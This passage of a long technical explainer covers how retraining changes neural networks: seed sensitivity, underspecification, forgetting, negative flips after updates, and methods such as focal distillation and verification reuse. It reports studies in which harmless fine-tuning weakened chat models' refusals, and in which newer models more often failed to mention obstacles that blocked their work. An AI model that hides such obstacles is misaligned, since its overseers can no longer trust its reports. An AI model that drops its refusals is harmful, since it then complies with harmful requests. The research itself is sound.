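3. Train both to the end with identical batches, augmentation and arithmetic.
4. Compare the final networks.

Their main comparison was the loss barrier. They blended the two final sets of weights in various proportions and measured how far the loss of the blend rose above the losses of the two networks. The networks lie in the same valley if the loss doesn't rise, and are separated by a ridge if it does.

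For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, changing one weight at the start of training was enough to produce a barrier. Small changes made after 0.5% of training, or about 125 steps, had far less effect. Halfway through, a change had to be about 10% of the initial weights' size to produce a barrier. Using a wider, shallower network or raising the learning rate more slowly at the start reduced the early sensitivity, but doing both didn't remove it.

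Summers and Dinneen reported results that seem to conflict with this. They kept training identical for the first 50 of 500 epochs before introducing randomness, and the final accuracies varied almost as much as with randomness from the start. But their randomness continued at every later step, while Kwok and colleagues made a single change. The studies also used different measures, and two networks with no barrier between them can still disagree on individual images.

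Language models can stay sensitive to tiny changes for longer. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 77 million weights for 5,000 steps. At step 2,000 they copied it, changed the copy's weights by a nominal 0.00001, and continued training both on the same text. After 200 more steps, the two models disagreed on the most likely next token (a word or part of one) 35.7% of the time, although their average loss was nearly the same. The change also altered 28 of 200 answers on PIQA, a set of two-option questions about everyday physics. Accuracy stayed at 56.0%, so 14 right answers must have become wrong and 14 wrong ones right. The same change made at step 4,000 altered no answers.

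Most of the predictions that changed had small margins, so the average loss hardly moved. Changing the optimiser's running averages of past gradients had about as much effect as changing the weights. Engineers therefore also disturb training when they save a model's weights without these averages and resume from them later.

Liu and colleagues developed a score to identify sensitive moments in training, but the learning rate predicted later divergence better (a correlation of 0.98, against 0.64 for the score). The contrast between steps 2,000 and 4,000 may therefore largely reflect the learning rate. The effect was also much weaker in OLMo, an already trained model with 1.5 billion weights, where small changes altered 2.3% of top predictions on average. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, also found larger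 models more consistent. Large models trained with different seeds became more alike again late in training, but small ones did not.

### Fine-tuning compared with training from scratch

Fine-tuning starts from weights that are already past the most sensitive stage of training. Kwok and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. Changing the weights by up to 1% of their initial size early in fine-tuning produced no measurable barrier, while a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 from random weights had large barriers. Fine-tuning was less stable when the first round of training had been very short.

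In language models, longer pre-training sometimes made fine-tuning less stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT, an older language model, that had been pre-trained for 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps. On two of five tasks, the version with the most pre-training had the highest barriers. On one of these tasks, judging whether a sentence answers a question, it was also the most accurate after fine-tuning, at 91% compared with 84% for the version with the least pre-training. Longer pre-training also made OLMo less stable when it was fine-tuned on maths problems. The researchers suspect that long pre-training fits a model so closely to its original data that small changes disrupt it more easily. They averaged only two runs per setting, so the exact ranking of the versions is uncertain.

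Fine-tuning is usually the better way to limit changes caused by chance, because a fine-tuned network should stay closer to the old version than one trained from scratch would. But fine-tuning on new data alone can make the network forget what it learned earlier, a risk that training from scratch on all the data avoids.

### Steady accuracy despite changing answers

Jordan finds the same instability less worrying, because he thinks retraining changes many of a network's answers but hardly affects how good it is. He trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, with an average accuracy of 94.42%. He doesn't think the 1.4-percentage-point gap between the best and worst runs reflects a real difference in quality, though it looks like one.

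Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves to check whether runs that scored well on some images also scored well on others. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second. Rerunning training with different seeds and picking the highest score would therefore have gained almost nothing on new images.

Errors on different images were also nearly independent. One test image was classified correctly by 36.2% of the networks and another by 60.7%. If the two results are unrelated, 0.362 × 0.607 = 21.97% of the networks should get both right, and 21.83% did. Each image thus behaves like a biased coin that every training run tosses anew. If ε_i is the share of runs that misclassify image i, and there are n test images, the variance of test accuracy is

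(1/n²) Σ_i ε_i(1 − ε_i).

This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points, and Jordan observed 0.149. Subtracting the variances gives an estimated standard deviation of √(0.149² − 0.145²), or about 0.03 points, for true accuracy, meaning accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images.

The formula also shows that accuracy can stay steady while many answers change. The chance that one run gets image i right and the next gets it wrong is (1 − ε_i)ε_i, which is image i's term in the sum. A standard deviation of 0.145 points over 10,000 images means that the sum is about 210. Retraining this network with a new seed should therefore make about 210 correct answers wrong, a negative flip rate of 2.1%, and about 210 wrong answers correct. The two totals typically differ by only about 21 images.

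Training runs of more accurate networks usually disagree less with each other. Jiang and others showed in 2021 that the share of images on which two runs disagree should equal the error rate if the runs are well calibrated as a group. This means that among images that 30% of the runs label "cat", 30% really are cats. The true label then behaves like the answer of one more network, so a network disagrees with the truth as often as with another network. Summers and Dinneen's ResNet-14 fits this well, with 10.0% errors and 10.7% disagreement. Their ImageNet network fits less well, with 28.1% errors and 20.7% disagreement.

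Jordan found that true accuracy does vary when training is too short, with a standard deviation of 0.52 points after four epochs. It also varies when training is unstable. In 1,000 fine-tuning runs on a paraphrase-recognition task, the standard deviation was 2.08 points for BERT-large, compared with 0.21 for the smaller BERT-base. When training is this unstable, it is worth training several times and keeping the best network. Starting from pre-trained weights, as BERT-large does, doesn't guarantee a stable result.

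The other exception is that runs with nearly the same true accuracy on images like their training data can differ more on other kinds of image. Across 1,000 ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet, the standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary photographs but 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object.

### Behaviour that the training data leave open

When many networks fit the training data equally well, the data don't determine how the trained network will behave on other inputs. This is called underspecification. Suppose, for example, that a linear classifier has one input for "cow shape" and another for "green background", and the two have the same value in every training picture because all the cows stand on grass. If the desired score is that shared value, any pair of weights that adds up to 1 fits the training data perfectly.

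Gradient descent always changes both weights by the same amount here, because the two inputs are always equal. The difference between the weights therefore stays as it was at the start:

| | Initial weights | Final weights | Score for shape = 1, background = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 0.3 and −0.1 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Second run | −0.2 and 0.2 | 0.3 and 0.7 | −0.4 |

Both classifiers are perfect on the training data and on any test set of cows on grass. One gives a cow on a beach a positive score and the other gives it a negative score, and this difference comes only from their random starting weights. More training pictures would help if they showed cows elsewhere, but not if they showed cows on grass. This loss has no ridges, so underspecification can occur without small differences being amplified.

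The effect can be large. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports on a speech recognition model that researchers adapted six times with different seeds, using 460 hours of recordings. The six versions' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. With a larger model and three seeds, the ranges were 0.06 points on LibriSpeech and 2.66 on Common Voice. Testing only on audiobooks would have missed the larger differences. The paper identifies this pattern with the underspecification that D'Amour and others described earlier.

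*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) raises a related problem in medical imaging. Two copies of the same model trained with different seeds can differ by a statistically significant amount, so a significant difference between an old model and a new one may be weak evidence of which design is better.

Ordinary training also leaves open how a network responds to a few recoloured pixels, so two versions with equal accuracy may differ there too.

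### Forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new data. It happens because the network uses the same weights for many inputs. For example, suppose a linear classifier has weights 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 and answers "yes" when the score is positive. An old input (1, 1, 0) correctly scores 0.2. A new input (0, 1, 1) scores 0.3, but the right answer is "no". A training step subtracts 0.3 from the second and third weights, which the new input uses. The new input now correctly scores −0.3, but the old one scores −0.1, which is wrong. Nothing corrects this mistake if the old input is no longer in the training data.

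The standard remedy is replay, mixing old examples into the new data. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) points out that this is rarely possible for people who fine-tune someone else's language model, because the original data are usually at least partly secret. The paper derives an upper limit on how much each training step can damage old abilities. At a constant learning rate, this limit is highest when the loss is high, typically early in fine-tuning. The paper therefore adapts the learning rate to the loss to keep the limit constant.

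Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, froze different groups of weights during training to find where forgetting happens in language models. They found that forgetting was concentrated in the output embeddings of tokens that rarely occurred in the new text. A token's output embedding is the list of weights the model uses to score that token as the next in the text. With cross-entropy loss, each training step raises the score of the correct token and lowers all the others, so a token that never occurs in the new text only has its score lowered. The same should happen to an image classifier's scores for any classes missing from the photographs used to fine-tune it.

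Han and colleagues tested a one-line change to the optimiser on models with 160 million to 12 billion weights. It removed 39 to 68% of the forgetting in seven of eight settings, and the eighth was unstable. In one setting, adding replay raised the reduction to 80%. Repairing the affected embeddings after training reversed less than 5% of the forgetting, so the protection has to work during training.

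Huang, Cheng and Wang (2025) had more success with a repair after training in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning*. They undid some of the changes made by fine-tuning, chosen partly by how large each change was relative to the original weight. This limited forgetting to 0.25% and kept 99.67% of the accuracy on the new tasks. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Han and colleagues repaired only the output embeddings, while Huang and colleagues could undo changes throughout the network.

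Some forgotten abilities may still be in the network. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) cites a study by Kotha and others that concluded that fine-tuning biases a model's inference of which task it has been given, rather than erasing its abilities. If so, a little further training or a clearer instruction might restore an old ability, though until then people using the updated model still get wrong answers.

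## New errors after an update, and training methods that reduce them

A retrained network can have a lower error rate than the old one and still fail on many inputs that the old one handled correctly. Suppose an update raises a classifier's accuracy from 80% to 82%. It may have fixed 8% of all cases (positive flips) and broken another 6% (negative flips), which would be 60,000 new errors in a million cases.

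### Counting flips

Only the flips change the error rate, so the earlier formula for accuracy can also be written as

new error rate − old error rate = negative flip rate − positive flip rate.

In the example, 18% − 20% = 6% − 8%. The accuracies alone don't determine the flip rates, because any two rates that are two points apart would fit. The negative flip rate could be anything from 0%, if the new version got everything right that the old one did, to 18%, if all its errors were new.

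A negative flip rate is hard to judge without knowing how accurate the two versions are. Yan and colleagues, who worked at Amazon, therefore also divide it by the rate that two unrelated networks would produce:

relative negative flip rate = negative flip rate / (old accuracy × new error rate).

If the two networks in the example made errors independently, 0.80 × 0.18 = 14.4% of images would be negative flips, so 6% is 42% of the rate expected by chance. Real networks stay below the chance rate because they learn from similar data and misclassify many of the same images.

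### How often image classifiers regress

Replacing one of the two equally accurate ResNet-152 networks described earlier with the other causes about 5.2% negative flips on ImageNet, if their disagreements split evenly. Replacing AlexNet, from 2012, with the far more accurate ResNet-152 still caused 3%, so AlexNet had correctly labelled about one in seven of the photographs that the new network got wrong.

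Yan and colleagues also tested smaller updates on ImageNet:

| Update | Old error rate | New error rate | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 trained again | 30.2% | 30.3% | 6.4% |
| ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 | 30.2% | 25.9% | 4.9% |
| ResNet-18 to DenseNet-161 | 30.2% | 22.9% | 4.0% |
| ResNet-50, twice as many training images | 28.6% | 23.7% | 4.0% |
| ResNet-50, from 500 classes to 1,000 | 19.3% | 23.7% | 8.1% |

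The last update caused the most new errors, although the test used only photographs from the original 500 classes. The new network had 500 more labels that it could wrongly assign to those photographs.

Fine-tuning the old network helped only a little compared with training a new one from scratch. With twice as many training images, it reduced negative flips from 4.0% to 3.3% but raised the error rate by 1.3 percentage points. With the added classes, it barely changed the rate of negative flips.

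More data does not always reduce negative flips either. Benkert, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024), in *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets*, retrained networks in rounds, adding newly labelled images each time. Accuracy rose on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but the negative flip rate fell on CIFAR-10 and rose on CIFAR-100. When they used only some of the 100 classes, the rate fell with 5 or 20 classes but still rose with 50. They suggest that when a network has few examples per class, its decision boundaries are unsettled, so each new batch of images can move them.

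Some of that rise may come from improved accuracy alone, because a network that is usually wrong has few right answers to lose. If two networks each had accuracy a and their errors were independent, the negative flip rate would be a(1 − a), which is 9% at an accuracy of 10% and grows to 25% at 50%.

### Copying the old network where it was right

Yan and colleagues use the term "positive-congruent training" for any method that tries to lower both the error rate and the negative flip rate. The obvious approach is to give extra weight in the loss to training images that the old network classified correctly. In their tests with a ResNet-18, this lowered the negative flip rate only from 6.44% to 5.72%. On iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals, the rate rose from 7.77% to 11.07%.

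Reweighting does little because it gives the new network no extra information. The label "cat" is already in the training data, and counting it twice doesn't show how the old network recognised the cat or how it would treat similar images. Yan and colleagues also found it hard to choose a weight large enough to have an effect without making the network memorise the reweighted images.

Their own method, focal distillation, has the new network copy the old one's scores. Distillation in general means training one network to reproduce another's outputs. Focal distillation adds this penalty to the ordinary loss:

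Σ_i [α + β × c_i] × ½ Σ_j (f_j^new(x_i) − f_j^old(x_i))².

The inner sum covers all labels j and measures how far the new scores are from the old ones. The value of c_i is 1 if the old network labels image i correctly and 0 if it doesn't. With α = 1 and β = 5, differences from the old scores are penalized on every image, but the penalty for the same difference is six times as large on images that the old network labels correctly.

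Suppose the old network gave an image 4 points for "cat" and 1 for "dog", and the new one gives it 2 and 3, so the answer changes from "cat" to "dog". Half the squared distance between the two sets of scores is ½ × (2² + 2²) = 4. The penalty is 24 if the picture shows a cat, since the change is then a negative flip, but only 4 if it shows a dog, since the change then corrects a mistake.

The table shows the results when Yan and colleagues retrained ResNet-18 in different ways. The positive flips can be calculated from the error rates.

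| Training of the second network | Error rate | Negative flips | Positive flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.29% | 6.44% | 6.39% |
| Extra weight on old successes | 29.34% | 5.72% | 6.62% |
| Copying on old successes only (α = 0, β = 1) | 31.52% | 5.25% | 3.97% |
| Copying equally everywhere (α = 1, β = 0) | 31.12% | 3.90% | 3.02% |
| Focal distillation (α = 1, β = 5) | 30.47% | 2.35% | 2.12% |
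| Focal distillation (α = 1, β = 20) | 33.55% | 6.94% | 3.63% |

Focal distillation removed almost two-thirds of the negative flips and barely changed the error rate. It also removed two-thirds of the positive flips, so the new network mostly repeats the old one's answers, right or wrong. Copying the old network only on the images it classified correctly worked less well than copying it on all of them. Yan and colleagues say this is because the new network has to learn the old one's behaviour from all the images. Putting too much weight on the images the old network got right raised both the error rate and the number of negative flips.

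Keeping the new network close to the old one sacrifices little when both have the same design, but more when the new one is better. In the update from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, focal distillation reduced negative flips by 2.0 points but also reduced positive flips by 2.7 points. In another test, the old ResNet-18 was trained on half the data and the new ResNet-50 on all of it. Focal distillation lowered negative flips from 3.6% to 2.4%, but raised the error rate from 23.8% to 27.9%. For most purposes, that increase in errors would outweigh the reduction in negative flips.

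### Averaging many networks

An ensemble is a group of networks whose scores for an image are averaged to choose its label. Yan and colleagues used 16 ResNet-18s as the old version and another 16, trained separately, as the new one. Negative flips fell to 1.70%, although the new networks were trained without the old ones' predictions. The error rate was also lower, at about 26%.

A simple model explains the size of the effect. Let a network's margin on an image be m + e, where m is the average over many training runs and e varies randomly between runs with standard deviation σ. Averaging 16 independent networks leaves m unchanged and reduces the standard deviation of e to σ/√16 = σ/4. An answer flips only if e outweighs m. If values of m near zero are about equally common, the share of images at risk also shrinks to a quarter. The observed rate fell from 6.44% to 1.70%, a factor of 3.8.

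By this reasoning, averaging removes flips caused by chance in training but not those caused by a change in the data or the task. The results are consistent with this: when the number of classes rose from 500 to 1,000, ensembles lowered negative flips only from 8.1% to 6.7%, though each ensemble seems to have had just four networks.

The new ensemble has 187 million weights, compared with 12 million for a single network, and needs about 16 times as much computation per image. Yan and colleagues consider this impractical for large systems and present the ensemble as a target for methods that need less computation.

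### Losing robustness on particular images

Updates can also make individual images easier to attack. A robustness negative flip is a test image on which an attack failed against the old network but succeeds against the new one under the same limit. The attack starts over for each network, so it may find a different altered image each time.

*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) compares seven adversarially trained networks from RobustBench on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, with pixel changes of up to 8/255. Even when the new network was more robust overall, about 2 to 6% of the images could be attacked successfully on it but not on the old one. In one update, robust accuracy rose from 58.5% to 59.4%, while 6.3% of images became vulnerable and 7.2% were no longer vulnerable.

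These counts depend on the attack. An image counted as resistant if a single method, run for 50 steps, found no error. For some images, the attack may have missed a nearby error in the old network and happened to find one in the new network.

Ordinary focal distillation makes this problem much worse because it trains only on unaltered images. In one update, it lowered the error rate on unaltered images from 12.9% to 5.4% but raised the error rate under attack from 40.7% to 84.1%. The network relearned sensitive patterns that adversarial training had suppressed.

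Angioni and colleagues' method, robustness-congruent adversarial training, uses three networks: the old one, a more robust replacement that someone has already trained, and the final network, which starts as a copy of the replacement. For each training image, an attack looks for the allowed change x′ that makes the following loss as high as possible, and training then adjusts the final network's weights to lower it:

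γ × L(x′) + α × D(final, replacement) + β × c × D(final, old).

L is the ordinary loss, and D is half the squared distance between two networks' scores on x′. The value of c is 1 if the old network labels x′ correctly and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards correct answers under attack. The second keeps the final network close to the replacement, which preserves its general robustness. The third pulls it towards the old network, but only where c is 1. The three weights add up to 1, and the researchers chose them on 10,000 separate images to minimise the total of both kinds of negative flip.

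They tested the method on the ten updates that lost the most robustness among those that improved both accuracy and robustness. The table gives averages over the ten.

| Method | Error, unaltered images | Negative flips | Error under attack | Robustness negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replacement | 12.1% | 2.9% | 39.2% | 4.9% |
| Focal distillation | 7.4% | 1.3% | 54.3% | 16.0% |
| Focal distillation on attacked images | 9.5% | 1.7% | 43.6% | 7.1% |
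| Robustness-congruent training | 10.4% | 1.9% | 39.5% | 4.7% |

The new method avoided the damage the other two did, but it barely improved robustness over simply swapping the networks. The average gain was 0.18 percentage points, fewer than four of the 2,000 images, and robustness negative flips rose in three of the ten updates. It helped more clearly on unaltered images, where negative flips fell by a third. Angioni and colleagues acknowledge that their method only mitigates the loss of robustness. They also didn't test it on few-pixel attacks.

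### Language models

Flips are just as common in language systems. In *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP*, Cai, Mansimov and colleagues (2022) retrained programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Changing only the random seed caused negative flips on 3.4 to 3.7% of all sentences. A sentence counted as correct only if the program got its whole structure right. They also moved a program that turns voice assistant requests into commands to a larger language model. Its accuracy rose by only 1.3 points, and a quarter of the new version's errors were on requests that the old version had converted correctly.

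In backward-congruent re-ranking, the new language model generates several candidate answers, and the old model selects the one to which it assigns the highest probability. This reduced regression more than distillation or ensembles in every update tested, and it also improved accuracy. However, both models have to keep running.

Companies often adapt a general model to their own task with an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the general model's own weights stay fixed. When the supplier updates the general model, the company has to train a new adapter. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) did this for several open models and found negative flip rates that reached more than 60%.

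That figure comes from summarising conversations and isn't comparable with the others. The study scored each summary by how many words it shared with one written by a person, and counted any drop in score as a negative flip. Two equally good models that word their summaries differently would have a negative flip rate of nearly 50%. On the multiple-choice tests in the study's main results, the rates were 2.5% to 11.6%.

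Negative flips were more frequent when the update brought little overall improvement. Llama 2 was only 0.2 points more accurate than Llama 1 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, but 10.3% of its answers were negative flips. Phi 1.5 was 37 points more accurate than Phi 1, and 2.5% of its answers were negative flips. This is again partly arithmetic, because a weak old model has few right answers that an update could turn wrong. Phi 1 solved only 3.4% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, so its successor couldn't have had more than 3.4% negative flips. The actual rate was only 2.0%, but that was 59% of the problems Phi 1 had solved.

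The proposed remedy, MUSCLE, trains a compatibility adapter. It starts from the new task adapter and goes through the training text one token at a time. Where the model being trained already predicts the right token, it learns to match the new model's probabilities. Where it predicts the wrong one, it learns to match the old model's:

loss = (1/n) Σ_i [w_i × KL(old, trained) + (1 − w_i) × KL(new, trained)].

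Here n is the number of tokens, w_i is 1 if the prediction for token i is wrong and 0 if it is right, and KL is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The old model serves as a second teacher, but only on tokens the new model gets wrong. Training requires both versions, but the finished system runs only the new one.

| Update and test | Accuracy, ordinary update | Accuracy with MUSCLE | Negative flips, ordinary update | Negative flips with MUSCLE |
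|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to Llama 2, HellaSwag | 72.9% | 79.5% | 10.3% | 6.1% |
| Llama 1 to Llama 2, PIQA | 74.8% | 79.3% | 11.6% | 7.6% |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, HellaSwag | 78.0% | 77.9% | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, GSM8K | 48.2% | 50.7% | 5.9% | 4.2% |

The best result, a 40% reduction in flips on HellaSwag, came with a large gain in accuracy. Errors fell by 24%, which would have removed roughly 24% of the flips even if the model had been no closer to its predecessor. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that the adapter combines the knowledge of both versions, as an ensemble would. The method worked poorly when the new model was much better than the old one. It also requires access to both models' weights and does not cover updates that change how the model divides text into tokens.

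### New versions of commercial models

Most companies that use a commercial model can't retrain it, and suppliers eventually withdraw old versions. These models also add a difficulty that a fixed classifier doesn't have, since they may answer the same question differently each time. If the old version answers a question correctly with probability p and the new one with probability q, a single try with each produces a negative flip with probability

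p × (1 − q).

When p and q are both 0.5, that probability is 25%, even though nothing has changed. Counting flips from one run of each version therefore mixes real changes with random ones.

In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked three OpenAI models the same 900 questions, repeating each question 50 times per model. They called a question reliably worse if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points between versions and the drop was statistically significant after correcting for testing many questions at once. When they randomly shuffled the version labels 1,000 times, no question met these criteria in at least 95% of the shuffles.

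| Update | Type of question | Change in average score | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Specialist knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Specialist knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
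| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Even where the average score rose, the updated models did reliably worse on 4.4 to 8.3% of the questions. These shares are probably higher than in everyday use, because Xu and Wu chose tests that were neither very easy nor very hard for the models. The mathematics results come from only 100 questions.

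A single try per model would have been a poor substitute for repeated tries. Across all the comparisons, including a direct move from GPT-5.4 to Sol, 202 results were reliably worse. One randomly chosen try with each version showed a negative flip in only 87 of them. It also showed 88 negative flips among the other results, including eight on questions that had reliably improved.

Some regressions matter only to certain users. The 3.9-point drop in instruction following was measured with strict scoring, which requires exactly the requested format. With looser scoring, which allows small differences in format, the drop was 0.04 points. A person reading the answer might not notice any difference, but a program that relies on a fixed format could stop working.

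Users also rely on model habits that they never asked for. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested how well successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 met particular requirements, such as making the answer easy to skim, and found that 22.9% of the cases got worse. Compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of the requirements that the prompt didn't mention, almost twice the share for those it stated. The August version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to give skimmable answers. Writing requirements into the prompt should therefore prevent some regressions, but only for habits that the user knows about.

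Reverting to an older version can also introduce errors. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge whether a document answers a search query. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was better overall than version 3.1, yet it misjudged 5.7% of the cases that the older model had judged correctly. The study found that reverting after a successful upgrade can break even more cases, since every error the upgrade fixed (a positive flip) comes back (a negative flip).

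### Fine-tuning that weakens refusals

An update can damage behaviour that is unrelated to the new data. Chat models learn late in training to refuse harmful requests, and further fine-tuning on harmless text can undo this. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 versions of eight chat models, each with 8 to 32 billion weights, by fine-tuning them on harmless data. In 84 versions, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

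Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests. After training on 1,600 examples of general instructions and answers, it complied with 34 to 59%, depending on the dataset and the random seed. One of these versions began to give a plan when asked how to rob a bank. After the same amount of training on GSM8K math problems or on medical exam questions, the model complied with no more than 1.4% of harmful requests.

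Across the models, training on general instruction data usually weakened refusals, while training on narrow tasks usually didn't. GSM8K was an exception in OLMo-2-13B, where it weakened them by 23 to 35 points. Three runs that differed only in their random seed were typically 5 points apart, and in one case 26, so a single safe result is weak evidence that the next run with the same data will also be safe.

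By contrast, *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K substantially weakened the safety of Llama-3.1-8B. The two studies used the same model and dataset, so differences in the training settings or safety tests probably explain the conflicting results. *RefusalGuard*'s method tries to protect the internal patterns that lead to a refusal while the model learns the new task. It preserved refusals much better and remained competitive on the maths problems.

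One explanation would be forgetting, meaning that the model no longer recognises harmful requests. Cao and colleagues tested this with a probe, a linear classifier that reads the model's internal numbers and predicts whether a request is harmful. They trained it on the original model and applied it unchanged to every fine-tuned version, at two points in the text:

1. At the last token of the request, the probe still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions.
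2. At the last token before the answer begins, the probe separated the two groups less clearly. The gap between their average scores, measured relative to the spread of scores within the groups, shrank to a median of 38% of its original value in versions with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others. A probe with its original threshold missed a median of 39% of the harmful requests here.

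So the models still encode that a request is harmful, but this information has less effect at the point where the answer starts. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly argues that harmless fine-tuning, sometimes on as few as 100 examples, disrupts a mechanism near the output that turns recognition into refusal. Cao and colleagues' evidence is a strong correlation, and they caution that a probe shows what information is present, not what the model uses. If they are right, a repair should target the link between recognition and refusal, since the model doesn't need to relearn what is harmful.

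Developers of leading models also see mixed results. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compared two new models with the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two other tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A single overall safety score could have hidden this change. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions without retraining. These results are average rates, so they don't show how many individual tasks got better or worse.

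### Average rates and individual cases

The training methods described above penalize the new version for departing from the old one, averaged over the training examples. The total penalty can still be low when the new version departs greatly from the old one on a few examples. These methods have even less control over inputs that aren't in the training data.

Angioni and colleagues prove a theorem that shows how much one can expect. Suppose that training finds the most accurate network whose negative flip rate on the training examples stays within a set limit. As the number of examples grows, its rate on new data approaches the intended limit, and the possible gap shrinks in proportion to

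1/√n₀,

where n₀ is the number of training examples that the old network got right. Four times as many examples halve the gap. The theorem assumes that the new data resemble the training data and that training finds the best possible network, which nobody can ensure for a deep network. Even then, it limits only the overall rate. With a rate of 0.1%, a million cases would still contain 1,000 new errors, and the theorem doesn't identify them.

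If flips were predictable, a system could send risky cases to the old version or to a person. Yan and colleagues found that images were more likely to flip when an ensemble was uncertain about them, but uncertainty didn't clearly separate the images that flipped from the rest. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tested a range of warning signs on open language models with about 7 to 9 billion weights. The new model's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler maths. For harder maths and programming, comparing the probabilities the two versions gave to the same answer helped more often. No sign was best for every update, and combining several rarely beat the best one. The programming results are uncertain because one of the two tests had only 10 to 17 negative flips per update.

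Sheng and Lu showed that sending risky cases back to the old model can work in principle, though it requires keeping both versions available. This approach makes new errors less likely, but ruling one out for a particular input would require a proof about the new weights.

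## How retraining voids a proof, and how proofs can be kept

When an update changes a network's weights, a property proved for the old version is no longer proved for the new one, although it may still hold. Engineers can use the old proof to help check the new network, or keep the weights within a region that a proof already covers during training. If the property no longer holds, they can try to repair the network.

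### A lost proof and a lost property

The two-input network used earlier to explain verification had a margin of h1 − h2 + 0.1, with h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2). The property was that the margin stays positive when x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.2 each change by up to 0.1. Suppose that retraining changes only the weight on h2, from −1 to −a:

margin = h1 − a × h2 + 0.1.

The first layer is the same as before, so interval bounds still show that h1 is at least 0.5 and h2 at most 0.5. The lower bound they give on the margin is therefore 0.6 − 0.5a.

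Both ReLUs receive positive values for every allowed input, so the exact margin is (1 − a)x1 + (1 + a)x2 + 0.1. If a is above 1, the margin is lowest at x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.1, where it equals 0.8 − 0.5a.

| a | Interval bound | True minimum | Margin at the original input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 1.3 | −0.05 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| 1.7 | −0.25 | −0.05 | 0.29 |

The interval proof fails at a = 1.3, but the property is still true and a tighter method can prove it. At a = 1.7 the property is false, so no verifier can prove it unless the network is changed to make it true again.

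Testing could easily miss this loss. At a = 1.7, the original input still passes with a margin of 0.29. The inputs that fail form a triangle at one corner of the allowed square and cover 1.7% of its area. Twenty inputs chosen at random from the square would all pass about 72% of the time.

The same formulas give a safe range for the weight a. Interval bounds prove the property for every a below 1.2, and exact analysis proves it for every a below 1.6. Either result covers a whole set of networks, so an update that changes only this weight and keeps it inside the range needs no new proof.

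### Checking the new network with help from the old proof

A small update changes the margin only slightly, so a verifier can bound the change and subtract it from the old minimum. In the example, the new margin is lower than the old one by (a − 1) × h2, which is at most 0.5(a − 1) when a is above 1. At a = 1.3, the drop is at most 0.15. The old minimum was 0.3, so the new margin is at least 0.15 and the property holds. This argument proves the property for every a below 1.6, whereas interval bounds on the new network alone prove it only up to 1.2. Differential verification applies the same idea to larger networks by bounding how far two networks' outputs can differ over a set of inputs.

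Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, reuse the ranges of values that the old proof established for each layer. A program checks that each layer of the new network maps every value in its old input range to a value in its old output range. If every layer passes and the last range satisfies the property, the new network is safe. Each check involves only one layer, and the checks can run at the same time.

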